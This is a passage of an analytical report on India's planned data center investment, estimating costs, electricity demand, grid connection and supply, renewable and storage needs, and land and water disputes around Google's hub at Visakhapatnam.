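A megawatt of data center capacity in India costs about $39 million with Nvidia's chips and servers, and about $6.7 million without any servers. Three other estimates are close to the lower figure and far too low to include AI servers. ICRA's *Data Centres* (2025) forecasts ₹90,000 crore of investment by March 2028 while colocation capacity doubles to about 2,450 MW, or roughly $8 million per megawatt. Bajpai and Mothkoor's *Powering the AI Era* cites forecasts that India will add 3 GW by 2030 for $20 to $25 billion, or $7 to $8 million per megawatt. According to Makhana Mornings' *The power-system test behind Andhra Pradesh’s new data-centre plans* (2026), the energy company ReNew wants to build a 1 GW data center near Visakhapatnam for ₹67,000 crore, or about $7 million per megawatt.

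At these prices, $200 billion buys about 5 GW of data centers with Nvidia's chips, or about 30 GW without servers. Tenants would have to spend almost $1 trillion of their own to fill 30 GW with Nvidia's chips, so the larger build-out isn't cheaper per gigawatt once that spending is included.

The company pledges mix both approaches, and some of the money is for cables, power plants and staff, which add no computing capacity. The $200 billion will therefore probably buy much less than 30 GW.

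### From gigawatts to terawatt-hours

A simple formula gives the electricity that a data center uses in a year:

**TWh per year = IT load in GW × PUE × average utilization × 8.76**

Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the site's total electricity use divided by what its IT equipment uses. At a PUE of 1.4, cooling and other overheads add 40 percent to the IT equipment's use. Average utilization is the share of the IT load that the equipment actually draws over the year. The last number converts gigawatts to terawatt-hours, since a year has 8,760 hours.

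At a PUE of 1.4 and 80 percent utilization, 1 GW of IT load would use 1 × 1.4 × 0.8 × 8.76, or about 9.8 TWh, a year. The table applies the same assumptions to $200 billion. The last column uses the 1,707 TWh that India supplied in the year to March 2026, according to the Ministry of Power's *Rising Electricity Demand* (2026).

| What the $200 billion buys | Cost per MW | IT load | Electricity per year | Share of India's supply |
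|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI data centers with Nvidia chips | $39m | 5 GW | 50 TWh | 3% |
| AI data centers with Google's or Amazon's chips | $29m | 7 GW | 68 TWh | 4% |
| Ordinary data centers with servers | $20m | 10 GW | 98 TWh | 6% |
| Sites without servers | $6.7m | 30 GW | 293 TWh | 17% |

The assumptions are reasonable for a large new site, but the estimate depends heavily on them. 1 GW would use 6.3 TWh a year with a PUE of 1.2 and 60 percent utilization, and twice that with a PUE of 1.6 and 90 percent utilization. India's existing sites are probably less efficient than the formula assumes. If cooling takes 39 percent of their electricity, as The Star reports, their PUE is at least 1.6.

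The formula's results are close to estimates by Kang and Chauhan of the research company S&P Global, who used data up to the middle of 2025. They put India's IT load at 1.4 GW and its data centers' electricity use in 2024 at about 13 TWh, and the formula gives 13.7 TWh for that load. They expect the load to grow by at least 5 GW by 2030 and annual electricity use to reach 57 TWh, compared with 63 TWh from the formula.

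Official figures for actual use are lower. The top civil servant at the electronics and IT ministry told a parliamentary committee that data centers were using about 1,020 MW, according to ThePrint's *India data centres consume Himachal-sized chunk of power, set to match Jharkhand* (2026). At that rate, they would use 8.9 TWh a year. India had 1,520 MW of data center capacity at the end of 2025, so this is only 5.9 TWh per gigawatt of capacity.

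Either much of the capacity is idle or the 1,520 MW already includes cooling. AI data centers will probably run closer to full capacity, because idle chips lose money quickly. But if they ran like India's existing sites, the $200 billion of Nvidia-based data centers would use 30 TWh a year instead of 50.

Kang and Chauhan's estimate that the 34,371 GPUs in the government's shared computing scheme would use about 2 TWh a year looks too high. It works out to more than 6 kilowatts per GPU, and an H100 needs less than a third of that, including its share of server and cooling power.

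The formula can also overstate consumption if the starting figure is a forecast of grid load. Grid planners usually count everything a site draws at its connection, including cooling, so multiplying by PUE would count the cooling twice. A grid load of 26.3 GW at 80 percent utilization uses 184 TWh a year. Treating it as IT load would raise the result to 258 TWh.

### What the forecasts count

In February 2025, the power ministry expected 22 upcoming data center projects to need a total of 5.64 GW by the financial year ending in March 2032, according to its *Regarding the Power Demand of Operational and Upcoming Data Centres in India* (2025). By December, it expected total data center demand of 13.56 GW, according to KNN India's *Data Centres Consume 1 GW Power, Demand Seen Rising Over 13 GW* (2025).

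The government gave parliament the same figure in March 2026, according to Millennium Post's *Power demand from data centres to reach 13.56 GW by 2031-32*. The Star cites an IT ministry forecast of 13.2 GW by 2032, close enough that it may come from the same work. In July, the power ministry projected 26.3 GW of additional load from AI data centers by 2031–32, according to S&P Global's *India power sector to face 26 GW load from AI data centers* (2026).

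Forecasts for 2030 are mostly lower. The research company Wood Mackenzie expects capacity to grow from 2.2 GW in 2025 to 12 GW, according to IANS's *India Data Centre Capacity to Hit 12 GW by 2030* (2026). An official factsheet in Prokerala's *India's data centre capacity likely to touch 8 GW by 2030* (2026) gives nearly 8 GW. It also cites 17 GW by 2031–32 from the Central Electricity Authority (CEA), the government body that plans the power system.

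The last column of the table uses the forecaster's own figure where there is one. The other figures are based on 80 percent utilization, except the one for the IT ministry's estimate of power draw, which is based on constant use. A range means it is unclear whether the capacity figure includes cooling.

| Date | Forecaster | Forecast | What it counts | Electricity per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
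| February 2025 | Power ministry | 5.64 GW by 2031–32 | Grid demand from 22 upcoming projects | 40 TWh |
| Mid-2025 | Kang and Chauhan | 57 TWh in 2030 | Existing sites, planned projects and announcements | 57 TWh |
| December 2025 and March 2026 | Power ministry | 13.56 GW by 2031–32 | Demand from all data centers | 95 TWh |
| March 2026 | Head of the IT ministry's staff | 4–5 GW in four to five years | Power that data centers draw | 35–44 TWh |
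| Spring 2026 | IT ministry | 13.2 GW by 2032 | Total capacity | 93–130 TWh |
| July 2026 | Wood Mackenzie | 12 GW by 2030 | Capacity in operation | 84–118 TWh |
| July 2026 | Power ministry | 26.3 GW more by 2031–32 | AI projects proposed to states | 184 TWh |
| September 2026 | Official factsheet | Nearly 8 GW by 2030 | Installed capacity | 56–78 TWh |
| September 2026 | CEA | 17 GW by 2031–32 | Demand from data centers | 119 TWh |

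Some of these forecasts differ less than they seem to. Energetica India's *India’s AI Data Centre Boom Set to Add 26.3 GW Load* (2026) reports that Indian data centers used 10 TWh in 2025, a figure that apparently also comes from Wood Mackenzie. That is about 4.5 TWh for each gigawatt of its capacity figure. If the ratio stayed the same, its 12 GW would use 55 TWh in 2030, almost the same as Kang and Chauhan expect from about half the capacity. The two firms' forecasts differ on capacity and on how heavily it will be used, but these differences nearly cancel out.

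### Why the official forecast nearly doubled

The power ministry based its July forecast on projects that developers had submitted to states, according to Energetica India. BTW Media also describes them as proposals. Many will shrink or be dropped, as happened with earlier pledges to states. A developer comparing offers from Andhra Pradesh and Karnataka could also submit the same project to both, which might inflate the total.

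The number of proposals has grown quickly. In February 2025 the ministry's list included one 200 MW project in Visakhapatnam, Andhra Pradesh. Google announced its 1 GW hub there eight months later, and by June 2026 the state was planning for 16 large data center projects in the area, according to Telangana Today's *Andhra Pradesh plans 15 GW transmission network for data centres* (2026). More have followed since the ministry's July forecast. On 12 November ReNew announced its 1 GW project, and another energy company, CleanMax, proposed a 2 GW computing park at Kurnool, in the same state.

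The planned sites are also much larger than existing ones. ThePrint's *Indian states are in a race for power grid dominance* (2026) links the 26.3 GW to more than 250 planned data centers, which would average about 105 MW each. India's roughly 270 existing sites average less than 6 MW.

To add 26.3 GW of load by March 2032, India would have to connect about 4.6 GW a year. Excluding cooling, that is about 3.3 GW of IT load a year, eight times what India added in 2025. The forecast is about three times the planned capacity Knight Frank counted at the end of 2025. It is more useful as an upper limit for grid planners, who have to start long before the data centers open, than as a prediction of what companies will build.

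ANI's *AI Data Centre Boom to Drive 26.3 GW Power Demand, Renewables Lead* (2026) quotes the junior power minister, Shripad Naik, as expecting "an additional load of 26.3 GW" from AI data centers, but it is unclear what the load would be added to. If he meant the earlier 13.56 GW, the total would be about 40 GW. He more likely meant what data centers use today, since the CEA's chairperson, Ghanshyam Prasad, talked in October about growth from less than 2 GW to 24–26 GW, according to Webindia123's *India's data-centre capacity may surge to 2426 GW* (2026; the headline is missing the dash in "24–26").

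### Which forecasts $200 billion would pay for

The next table shows the estimated cost of building the new capacity in four of these forecasts. For the three official ones, the IT load is the new grid load divided by a PUE of 1.4. Where a forecast gives total demand, the new grid load is that total minus about 1 GW of current use.

| Forecast | New IT load | Sites without servers | With ordinary servers | With Nvidia chips |
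|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kang and Chauhan, 2030 | 5 GW | $34bn | $100bn | $195bn |
| Power ministry, March 2026 | 9 GW | $60bn | $180bn | $350bn |
| CEA, September 2026 | 11 GW | $77bn | $230bn | $445bn |
| Power ministry, July 2026 | 19 GW | $126bn | $375bn | $730bn |

Kang and Chauhan's forecast is the best match for $200 billion of AI data centers. The factsheet's 8 GW by 2030 is also close, since the money would add 5 GW to the roughly 1.8 GW India already has, for a total of about 6.8 GW. The timing also roughly fits, because the five largest pledges would total about $196 billion by the end of 2030 if spread evenly.

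The March forecast of 13.56 GW fits within the $200 billion target only if most of the new capacity is for ordinary computing, or if tenants pay for many of the chips. Wood Mackenzie expects more than half of India's capacity to be for AI by 2030, up from an eighth in 2025. If its figures are IT load, building the 12 GW it forecasts would exceed the target, costing about $315 billion with Nvidia's chips in the AI data centers or about $250 billion with Google's or Amazon's.

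Building the forecast 26.3 GW would cost far more. The $200 billion could pay for the sites, but the tenants would have to spend about another $600 billion to fill them with Nvidia's chips. The total of $730 billion is within the $700 to $800 billion investment opportunity that Goyal mentioned in September, so he may have had a similar build-out in mind.

### The share of India's electricity

India's electricity demand peaked at a record 270.8 GW in May 2026, according to the Ministry of Power. S&P Global reports that the ministry estimates a peak of 289 GW for the financial year 2026–27 and more than 380 GW for 2031–32. If all 26.3 GW of new AI load ran at full power during the 2031–32 peak, it would make up about 7 percent of demand. Five gigawatts of IT load, with its cooling, would make up less than 2 percent.

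These peaks are uncertain. The government had expected peak demand of 270 GW in 2025–26, but the weather kept it lower, according to Construction World's *AI and Data Centres Could Raise India's Peak Power Demand*. The power minister, Manohar Lal Khattar, expects AI, data centers and electric vehicles together to add 30 GW to peak demand over five to six years, according to the same article. If data centers accounted for 26.3 GW of that, less than 4 GW would be left for electric vehicles.

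Over a whole year, the shares are similar. The Star puts India's yearly generation at about 1,900 TWh, more than the 1,707 TWh the ministry reports as supplied. The difference is probably mostly electricity that power plants use themselves or that companies generate for their own factories. The $200 billion of Nvidia-based data centers would use 2.6 percent of the higher total, instead of 3 percent of the lower one.

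Total demand will also grow before these data centers open. The CEA expects India's electricity needs to rise by 6.41 percent a year from 2024–25 to 2035–36, according to Down To Earth. At that rate, the country would need about 2,600 TWh in 2031–32. The 50 TWh would then be about 2 percent of the total, and the 184 TWh from the July forecast would be 7 percent. India's yearly supply grew by about 70 TWh in 2024–25, so 50 TWh spread over several years should be manageable for the country as a whole.

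Officials have played down the effect on national electricity use, with some justification. Abhay Karandikar, a member of the government think tank NITI Aayog, said in October that data centers use about 0.5 percent of India's electricity and might use 1 to 2 percent in the next decade or so, according to Webindia123's *Data centres' share in India's electricity use may rise to 2%* (2026). Two percent of the roughly 3,365 TWh that the government projects for 2035–36 is 67 TWh, enough to power today's data centers and the $200 billion of AI data centers.

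But it isn't nearly enough for the power ministry's July forecast. The next day Prasad said that even 24–26 GW was "not going to be much" as a share of overall demand. That load would use around 175 TWh a year, or 5 percent of the 2035–36 total. He also said the CEA had already included the growth in its plans. Karandikar and Prasad both sounded relaxed, but they seem to have been talking about very different amounts of electricity.

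### Why the local share can be much larger

Data centers cluster in a few cities, while the rest of India's electricity demand is spread across the country. Crisil expects three quarters of the roughly 6 GW of upcoming colocation capacity to be in Visakhapatnam, Mumbai and Hyderabad, according to Makhana Mornings' *The power and customer risks behind India’s data-centre forecast* (2026). An equal split of that share would give each city about 1.5 GW, almost as much data center capacity as all of India has now.

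A single data center campus can add substantially to a state's peak demand. With a PUE of 1.4, 1 GW of servers running at full power draws 1.4 GW from the grid, about 0.5 percent of the national peak estimated for 2026–27. In Telangana, where TCS plans a campus of up to 1 GW, the same draw would equal 8 percent of the state's peak demand of 17.2 GW in March 2025. The Central Electricity Authority projects a state peak of 24.2 GW by 2029–30, which would reduce one campus's share to about 6 percent, but the authority also expects a "huge load" from data centers there.

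The change would be bigger in Andhra Pradesh, where a planned transmission network around Visakhapatnam would support more than 15 GW of data center load by 2034, according to Deccan Chronicle's *AP Unveils Power Roadmap to Support 15GW Data Centre Demand*. That is almost as much power as all of neighboring Telangana used at its 2025 peak. It is also more than half of the 26.3 GW that the power ministry forecasts for data centers nationwide, though that forecast is for 2032.

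Data centers could use a third of Mumbai's electricity by 2030, The Star reports, and in some areas they already take up to 15 percent of local grid capacity. Even if the national forecasts are too high, a few large projects in the same area could strain its substations and power lines.

The CEA now wants states and power distribution companies to include data centers in their demand plans, according to Outlook Business. Pridhvitej Immadi, who runs the distribution company for eastern Andhra Pradesh, told ThePrint that the request covered a surge in demand and possible outages. He said the state has enough power and supplies homes and industry for 23 hours and 40 minutes a day. A data center would need its own backup for the other 20 minutes.

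## Connecting data centers to the grid and supplying them

India can probably generate enough electricity for the data centers that $200 billion would buy, but delivering it will be harder. A developer can build an average phase of a data center in 10 to 17 months. A new high-voltage line usually takes years, and one that supplies the Mumbai region took 16 years.

### How a large data center gets connected

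A small data center can take power from the local distribution company, but a large one has to connect to the transmission network, which carries electricity in bulk at high voltage. Jitesh Patil, who runs a distribution company in Telangana, said in ThePrint's *Data centre gold rush risks blackouts* (2026) that data centers need lines of at least 132 kilovolts (kV). Andhra Pradesh plans lines of 220, 400 and 765 kV for the clusters around Visakhapatnam, according to Power Peak Digest's *Andhra Pradesh plans transmission network for 15 GW data centre load*.

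Power Line's *Getting Future Ready* (2026) describes how a data center connects to the grid under standards that the Central Electricity Authority (CEA) drafted in 2026. The developer applies to the state transmission company or, for a direct link to the interstate grid, to the Central Transmission Utility of India. Engineers then study how the new load would affect the network. The developer submits technical data and computer models of its equipment, and the connection goes through testing and a trial run.

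A campus with 1 GW of servers can draw about 1.4 GW, including cooling. It would need at least three 500-megawatt transformers, a common size at 400 kV, and probably more. Another CEA draft would classify data centers as "critical loads", like hospitals and airports. According to Power Peak Digest's *CEA proposes major updates to transmission planning norms*, this classification would require full redundancy and, where feasible, lines from two separate sources. The campus would then need about 2.8 GW of connections, half of them normally on standby.

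The redundancy is expensive but helps prevent outages. Pillai, who heads the India Smart Grid Forum, an industry and government think tank, says AI training needs power 99.9 percent of the time and running finished models needs it 99.999 percent of the time. That allows nearly nine hours of outages a year for training and about five minutes for running models.

Who pays for grid connections depends on the network. At Ambernath, near Mumbai, the property developer Lodha will pay for the grid works serving nearly 3 GW of data centers and reimburse the cost of maintaining those works. The state regulator ruled that other users' tariffs must not include any of these costs, according to Construction World's *Maharashtra Approves Transmission For Rs 1.3 tn Data Centre Park*.

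Large users of the interstate grid pay a one-time charge of only ₹1 lakh per megawatt, or about $1 million for 1 GW, according to Power Peak Digest. They also provide a letter of credit, a bank's promise to pay if they don't. Grid companies recover most of the cost of shared lines over many years through regular charges on all network users.

### Why lines take longer than buildings

Indian tenders commonly allow two to three years to build a large transmission line, about as long as Google expects to take to build the first phase of its data center in Visakhapatnam. But work on the line often starts later, and it is more likely to be delayed because the line crosses the land of many owners. Outlook Business' *Will AI and Cloud Growth Push India's Data Centres to the Edge* reports that disputes over rights of way had delayed 14 interstate projects.

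Permission to connect to the grid can also be slow. In November 2026 the Central Electricity Regulatory Commission (CERC), which regulates the interstate grid, changed its access rules. An applicant can now withdraw if at least two years passed between approval in principle and the final grant, according to Headwaters Wire's *Indian regulator issues fourth amendment to grid connectivity regulations* (2026). The change suggests that such long waits are not rare.

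According to Mondaq, an earlier draft of the same amendment would let a user on a state's network also connect directly to the interstate grid if the state transmission company agrees. That could give a data center its second source of supply without a new line across the state.

### Sudden swings and disconnections

A data center's demand is steadier over a day than that of homes or offices, but AI training can make it vary widely from one second to the next. Thousands of GPUs calculate at the same time, then pause together to exchange results or save their work. Pillai says a large training site can swing between 500 MW and 100 MW within seconds to minutes, and that today's grid can't handle swings of more than 20 percent in seconds.

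Power plants' output must match demand at every moment. If demand falls suddenly, the grid's frequency and the local voltage rise until generators cut their output. Bajpai and Mothkoor add that data centers' electronics distort the current, which can affect sensitive equipment nearby, and that several campuses on the same substation put more stress on its transformers.

A fault can cause a bigger drop in demand. When the voltage dips, a data center's protection equipment may switch the servers to batteries within a fraction of a second. If every data center in an area does this, the grid loses all their demand at once. In July 2024, a fault on a 230 kV line in Virginia caused 60 data centers to disconnect, removing 1.5 GW of demand. According to Pillai's slides, the frequency rose from 60 to 61.2 hertz, but this is almost certainly wrong. On a grid as large as the one in the eastern United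 States, losing 1.5 GW of demand should raise the frequency by only a few hundredths of a hertz.

At the February summit, Samir Chandra Saxena, head of the national grid operator, Grid India, warned about data centers' "highly spiky" demand, according to Energetica India. Vajiram & Ravi's *India Power Grid & Data Centre Boom*, which summarizes press reports for civil service candidates, says a sudden loss of 1 to 2 GW could destabilize the grid.

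One such event seems unlikely to cause a national blackout. Das's *India sees 68 major renewable sector grid disturbances* reports 68 major disturbances at renewable energy sites between January 2022 and June 2025, with up to 7 GW of generation lost in a single event. These were losses of supply rather than demand, but they show that the national grid can survive a larger shock than the one in Virginia. The risk is greater around a cluster such as Visakhapatnam, where a jump in voltage could damage equipment or disconnect other users.

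### The rules proposed in 2026

The CEA's draft connection standards would require data centers and other large users with inverter-based equipment to stay connected during brief changes in voltage and frequency, which engineers call "riding through" a fault. The rule would apply to connected loads of at least 50 MW. Australia's energy rule-maker, the AEMC, has proposed a stricter threshold of 30 MW.

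Large users would also have to change how much power they draw when grid control centers instruct them to, according to SolarQuarter's *CEA releases draft 2026 grid connectivity regulations to strengthen renewable energy integration* (2026). AI companies could dislike this, since their chips lose value even when idle. But a data center could follow many of these instructions by switching to its batteries or delaying a training run.

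The CEA asked for comments on the standards by early September and appears not to have published a final version by early December. Enforcement will matter as much as the wording. India already had ride-through rules for wind and solar plants, but Das reports that most of the 68 disturbances involved plants that didn't comply with them.

Pillai wants AI data centers to warn grid controllers at least an hour before starting a large job. This is sensible for training runs, which companies plan in advance, but it wouldn't help with the swings during a run. He suggests handling those with batteries that respond within a tenth of a second. He also argues that India's current regulations weren't designed for single loads above 200 to 300 MW.

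Longer-term forecasting is mainly the states' job. In spring 2026, the CEA asked Maharashtra, Andhra Pradesh, Telangana and Tamil Nadu to plan generation, transmission and distribution for data centers. Patil said a surge of half a gigawatt could destabilize the network if his state doesn't plan its lines well. The CEA and the power ministry have also asked Telangana to look for sites with good transmission and enough water.

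The request came soon after the IT ministry's top official told a parliamentary committee that there was no plan yet for sourcing the extra power, as ThePrint reported in March. By October, the CEA's chairperson said the agency had already included data centers in its plans. Both statements can be true, because a national total can include data centers without identifying which substation will supply each campus.

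### Mumbai

Mumbai and Navi Mumbai, the newer city across the harbor, had 790 MW of data center capacity at the end of 2025, just over half of India's total. Mumbai itself has little land for power plants and few places where large transmission lines can enter, according to Urban Acres. Its electricity demand peaked at 4,642 MW in 2026, according to Electrical Mirror's *Tata Power to Invest ₹15,000 Crore in Mumbai Transmission Infrastructure*, and the utility Tata Power expects demand to reach about 6,500 MW by 2031.

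Transmission lines can take many years to build. The state approved the 228-kilometer line from Babhaleshwar to Kudus in 2010 and expected to finish it in 2013. It was not ready until March 2026 and can bring up to 3,000 MW more into the Mumbai region, according to Free Press Journal's *Mahatransco Commissions 400 kV Line To Boost Mumbai Region Power Supply*.

Not all of that power can reach the city. A direct-current link from Palghar district to suburban Mumbai carries up to 1,000 MW. Kudus is also in Palghar, so the link is probably the next part of the same route, and the two capacities shouldn't be added together. According to Power Peak Digest, a state committee has asked for more transformers at Kudus after reviewing problems that included the failure of a 220 kV cable near Navi Mumbai in March.

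Tata Power plans to spend ₹15,000 crore (about $1.6 billion) on Mumbai's network. It will build a 400 kV ring with 18 new substations, so that power can reach each point from two directions. It also wants to double its battery capacity to 200 MW by March 2027. *Tata Power Unveils Rs 15,000 Crore Mumbai Grid Upgrade* (2026) gives 2029 for the spending and 2031 for the ring, while Wire & Cable India's *Tata Power Unveils INR 15,000 crore Mumbai Transmission Expansion Plan by 2031* (2026) gives 2031 for the whole plan. Either way, a developer that starts an average data center now could finish it about three years before the ring is complete.

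In October, Tata Power reported an "opportunity pipeline" of 2.8 GW of data centers (Domain-b, *Tata Power builds 2.8 GW data centre pipeline*, 2026). These are possible customers rather than signed contracts. At full power they would add 60 percent to the city's 2026 peak demand, but Tata Power forecasts a rise of only about 1.9 GW by 2031, including demand from metro lines, homes and offices. It must therefore expect many of the projects to come later, shrink, go elsewhere or never happen.

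### The sources of supply

A data center can buy power from its distribution company or use open access, which lets a large user buy electricity from a chosen generator over the public grid. Open access is available for loads of 1 MW or more, according to Vajiram & Ravi. A company can also build or part-own a "captive" plant for its own use. Airtel's Nxtra has agreements for captive solar and wind plants to supply sites in three states.

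The table compares the main choices. The first figure is KPMG's for Mumbai. The others are rough estimates, based partly on typical Indian tender prices and fuel costs, and they exclude grid charges.

| Source | Cents per kWh | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary supply in Mumbai | 8 | Local network; mostly coal power at night |
| Solar, daytime only | 3 | No output at night |
| Wind | 4 | Varies by hour and season |
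| Solar with overnight batteries | 5–6 | Several cloudy days in a row |
| New coal plant | 6–7 | Years to build; conflicts with green pledges |
| Gas plant on imported fuel | 10–13 | Fuel price and supply |
| New nuclear plant | 5–8 | Unlikely to open before the mid-2030s |
| Diesel generators | 25 or more | Practical only as backup |

Large users in India usually pay more than their power costs to supply, which helps keep prices low for farmers and households. When a large user buys from another supplier through open access, the state adds a surcharge to replace some of the lost revenue. The surcharge and transmission charges can together add several cents per kilowatt-hour, enough to cancel most of the saving. Andhra Pradesh's separate distribution licenses may let the largest data centers avoid some of these costs.

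Gas is useful when the grid fails or demand peaks, but a poor choice for constant supply. India imports about half of its gas, and the crisis in the Middle East has made fuel prices less predictable. The CEA's generation plan includes only 20 GW of gas plants in 2035–36, compared with 315 GW of coal, according to Power Line's *National Generation Adequacy Plan (2026-27 to 2035-36)* (2026).

Nuclear power suits data centers because it runs day and night without burning fossil fuel. The new SHANTI Act lets private companies take part in nuclear power, and Pillai suggests small reactors for AI campuses. India has about 9 GW of nuclear capacity and plans to have 22 GW by 2035–36. Little of the increase is likely to arrive in time for the sites that companies want to open by 2030.

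### Whether renewables can run data centers at night

Shripad Naik, the junior power minister, told parliament in July that renewable energy would "primarily" serve the 26.3 GW of new AI load that his ministry forecasts. A senior official at the renewable energy ministry made a similar claim in webindia123's *India's growing clean energy capacity can support data centre expansion* (2026). The accuracy of both claims depends on whether they refer to total electricity supply over a year or supply at every hour.

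India looks able to add enough renewable generation to match the forecast load over a year, but it would have to build faster for data centers to run on additional renewable power. Between April 2023 and June 2026, it added 95 GW of solar and 15 GW of wind, according to *AI Data Centre Boom to Drive 26.3 GW Power Demand, Renewables Lead*. At typical output, these plants produce about 200 TWh a year, more than the 184 TWh that the forecast load would use. But India took more than three years to add them, an average of about 60 TWh of extra output each year. That is less than the growth in its total electricity supply in 2024–25, which was about 70 TWh.

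Supplying a data center with solar power is much harder at night. A constant load of 1 GW uses 24 GWh a day. If solar panels cover it directly for ten hours, batteries must deliver the other 14 GWh. Batteries lose about 13 percent of the energy that goes in, so the panels must produce about 26 GWh a day. At a good site, 1 GW of panels produces about 6 GWh on an average day, so the load needs about 4.4 GW of panels.

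| Data center load | Average demand | Solar needed | Storage needed each night |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant 1 GW | 1 GW | 4.4 GW | 14 GWh |
| $200bn of data centers with Nvidia chips | 5.7 GW | 25 GW | 80 GWh |
| Power ministry's forecast of 26.3 GW | 21 GW | 92 GW | 295 GWh |

For 1 GW, the panels and batteries would cost a little under $4 billion, at rough prices of $450,000 per megawatt of solar and $125 per kilowatt-hour of storage. That is about a tenth of the cost of a 1 GW AI data center with Nvidia chips, so a company that wants clean power at night can afford it. Adding wind would reduce the number of batteries needed, because it often blows at night and is strongest during the monsoon, when solar output falls.

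India's storage plans look large enough, but much of the storage will come late. The Central Electricity Authority plans 888 GWh by 2035–36, in batteries and pumped hydro plants, which store energy by pumping water uphill. The data center load that the power ministry forecasts would need a third of that by 2031–32, and homes will need storage on the same evenings.

The rules under discussion would help only a little at first. The Central Electricity Authority's *Technical Standards for Construction of Electric Plants and Electric Lines* (2026), another draft, would require new ground-mounted solar plants to install batteries from July 2027. The batteries would have to be able to supply 10 percent of the plant's capacity for two hours. For 4.4 GW of panels, that is 0.88 GWh, enough to run a 1 GW data center for 53 minutes. The government also plans to issue rules by March 2027 that would require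 distribution companies to buy storage, but it hasn't decided how much, according to Business Standard's *Govt plans mandatory energy storage rules for power distributors by March* (2026).

Until much more storage is operating, coal will provide most of data centers' electricity at night, even if their owners buy enough solar power to match their use over the year. Outlook Business reports that even most "green" data centers get only 25 to 30 percent of their power from renewables, about what solar without storage could supply. The CEA's chairperson said in October that storage "is not an issue" because it would arrive very soon, according to Webindia123, but that is too optimistic for the first large sites.

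*The Duck and The Camel* (Sanyal and Dev, 2026) reports that India's record demand in May came at 3:45 p.m., when solar plants still produce a lot of power. A data center adds just as much demand at 9 p.m., when solar plants produce nothing. It therefore increases the need for other power plants by more than its share of the afternoon peak suggests.

### New lines and wasted solar power

India's main transmission plan covers 2022 to 2032 and would cost about ₹9.16 lakh crore ($97 billion). In July, companies were building 39,792 circuit kilometers of interstate lines and 30,387 within states. India completed 8,830 circuit kilometers in the year to March 2025. At that pace, the lines under construction would take about eight years to finish, compared with less than five at the pace the government had planned for that year.

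On 30 September 2026 the cabinet approved the third phase of the Green Energy Corridor, a program to build transmission lines for renewable power. According to Das in *GEC III*, this phase will cost ₹1.86 lakh crore (about $20 billion), strengthen networks within states to carry up to 135 GW, and add 50 GWh of batteries by March 2033. The lines would be a big improvement, since 135 GW is nearly half of the 296 GW of renewable capacity India had in August. The batteries would cover less than two thirds of what $200 billion of Nvidia-based data centers would need each night. The program ends a year after the period covered by the power ministry's forecast.

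Solar developers can build a plant much faster than a grid company can build a transmission line. When a line is full, or the country has more power than it can use, the grid operator orders plants to reduce their output. On 5 April 2026, Maharashtra cut about 887 MW of solar power to control the grid's frequency, according to Power Peak Digest. That is more than the total data center capacity of Mumbai and Navi Mumbai at the end of 2025.

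More data centers could use some of this wasted power, but only if transmission lines reach them. Officials are considering sites outside the big cities and close to solar and wind farms. These sites would best suit AI training, which doesn't need quick responses. They would reduce the need for long transmission lines but not eliminate it, because the data centers would still need power at night.

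Some of the grid's capacity is also reserved but unused. In July, CERC moved to release 15.7 GW of interstate connections reserved for renewable projects that had found no buyer for their power (Ojha, 2026, *India's CERC moves to unlock 15.7GW of renewable grid capacity*). Other power plants could use these connections without waiting for new lines.

### Who pays if data centers come late

If a grid company waits for construction of a data center to start before building a power line to it, the data center may be ready years before the line. Building the line early creates the risk that the data center never opens and someone has to pay for an unused line. At Ambernath, Lodha takes this risk, and Google has agreed to pay for its own dedicated lines. On shared networks, most of the risk falls on other electricity users.

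Andhra Pradesh is especially exposed because it has chosen to build ahead of demand, a strategy its top energy official calls "Infrastructure First". Its plan for nearly 15 GW is based on projects with an IT load of about 9.1 GW. Projects Today (2025) reported that power lines for 5 GW of green hydrogen and ammonia plants nearby, around Visakhapatnam, would cost ₹8,386 crore, or about ₹1.7 crore per megawatt. At that price, a network for 15 GW would cost about ₹25,000 crore ($2.7 billion). If half of the data centers never opened, about $1.3 billion of that spending would be unnecessary.

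The interstate charge of ₹1 lakh per megawatt would cover less than 1 percent of that cost, so it does little to discourage speculative applications. Renewable developers face a stronger penalty of ₹3,000 per megawatt for each day they are late in starting operations, according to Gautam's *CERC Framework Offers Lifeline To Malwa-Nimar Green Projects In Indore*. For a 1 GW plant, that is about $12 million a year. Data centers don't appear to face an equivalent daily charge.

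Gujarat's experience with hydrogen suggests that building transmission lines in stages could be cheaper. Planners there assumed that hydrogen and ammonia plants would need about 9.25 GW by 2031, but by the end of 2025 they had received only one application, for 0.575 GW. They postponed part of the transmission network until companies' plans became clearer, according to Power Peak Digest. Andhra Pradesh could likewise build the first lines now and add later ones only when data center companies have signed contracts or provided guarantees that cover the cost.

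## Land, water and local opposition: the Google site at Visakhapatnam

Google's $15 billion hub at Visakhapatnam has land, environmental clearances and an opening date, but it also faces at least five legal challenges and organized opposition. Residents object to losing farmland, and many fear that the data centers will take scarce water and power and bring few jobs. Activists, including the local campaign group Human Rights Forum, want a moratorium on new data centers across Andhra Pradesh until independent studies of their effects are public.

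### Why Google chose the city

Google's Alexander Smith told AFP that Visakhapatnam is one of the few places with everything the company looks for: nearby users, skilled workers, room for new clean energy and good local partners (Gulf News, *Why Google’s massive $15b AI data centre in India has sparked protests*, 2026). Cables could also run from the coast to South Africa and Australia, which would make the state India's third big landing point after Mumbai and Chennai. BehanBox's *‘Distributing Land Like Candy’* (2026) lists the transmission network that serves the city's steel plant as another attraction.

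The state also offered the project incentives worth more than ₹22,000 crore (about $2.3 billion), BehanBox reports, or 15 percent of what Google plans to invest. They cover land, water, electricity and taxes. The package is generous, even though some of it is revenue that the state would never have collected without the project. A $15 billion site might pay about $90 million a year in income tax under the safe harbour. At that rate it would take about 25 years to match the incentives, and the central government, which collects the tax, passes only part of it on to the states.

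In April 2026 the state also promised to help the developer with any clearances it needs because of a nearby wildlife sanctuary and a nuclear submarine base, according to The News Minute's *Vizag Google Adani AI data centre*.

### Three campuses on 600 acres

The state first set aside 480 acres and later raised this to 601. It allotted the land to three companies owned by the Adani Group, one for each campus, rather than to Google.

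| Campus | Land | Planned power supply | Environmental clearance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tarluvada | 266 acres | 1,626 MW, shared with Rambilli | 18 April 2026 |
| Rambilli | 174 acres | Included above | 18 April 2026 |
| Adavivaram and Mudasarlova | 160 acres | 512 MW | 10 June 2026 |

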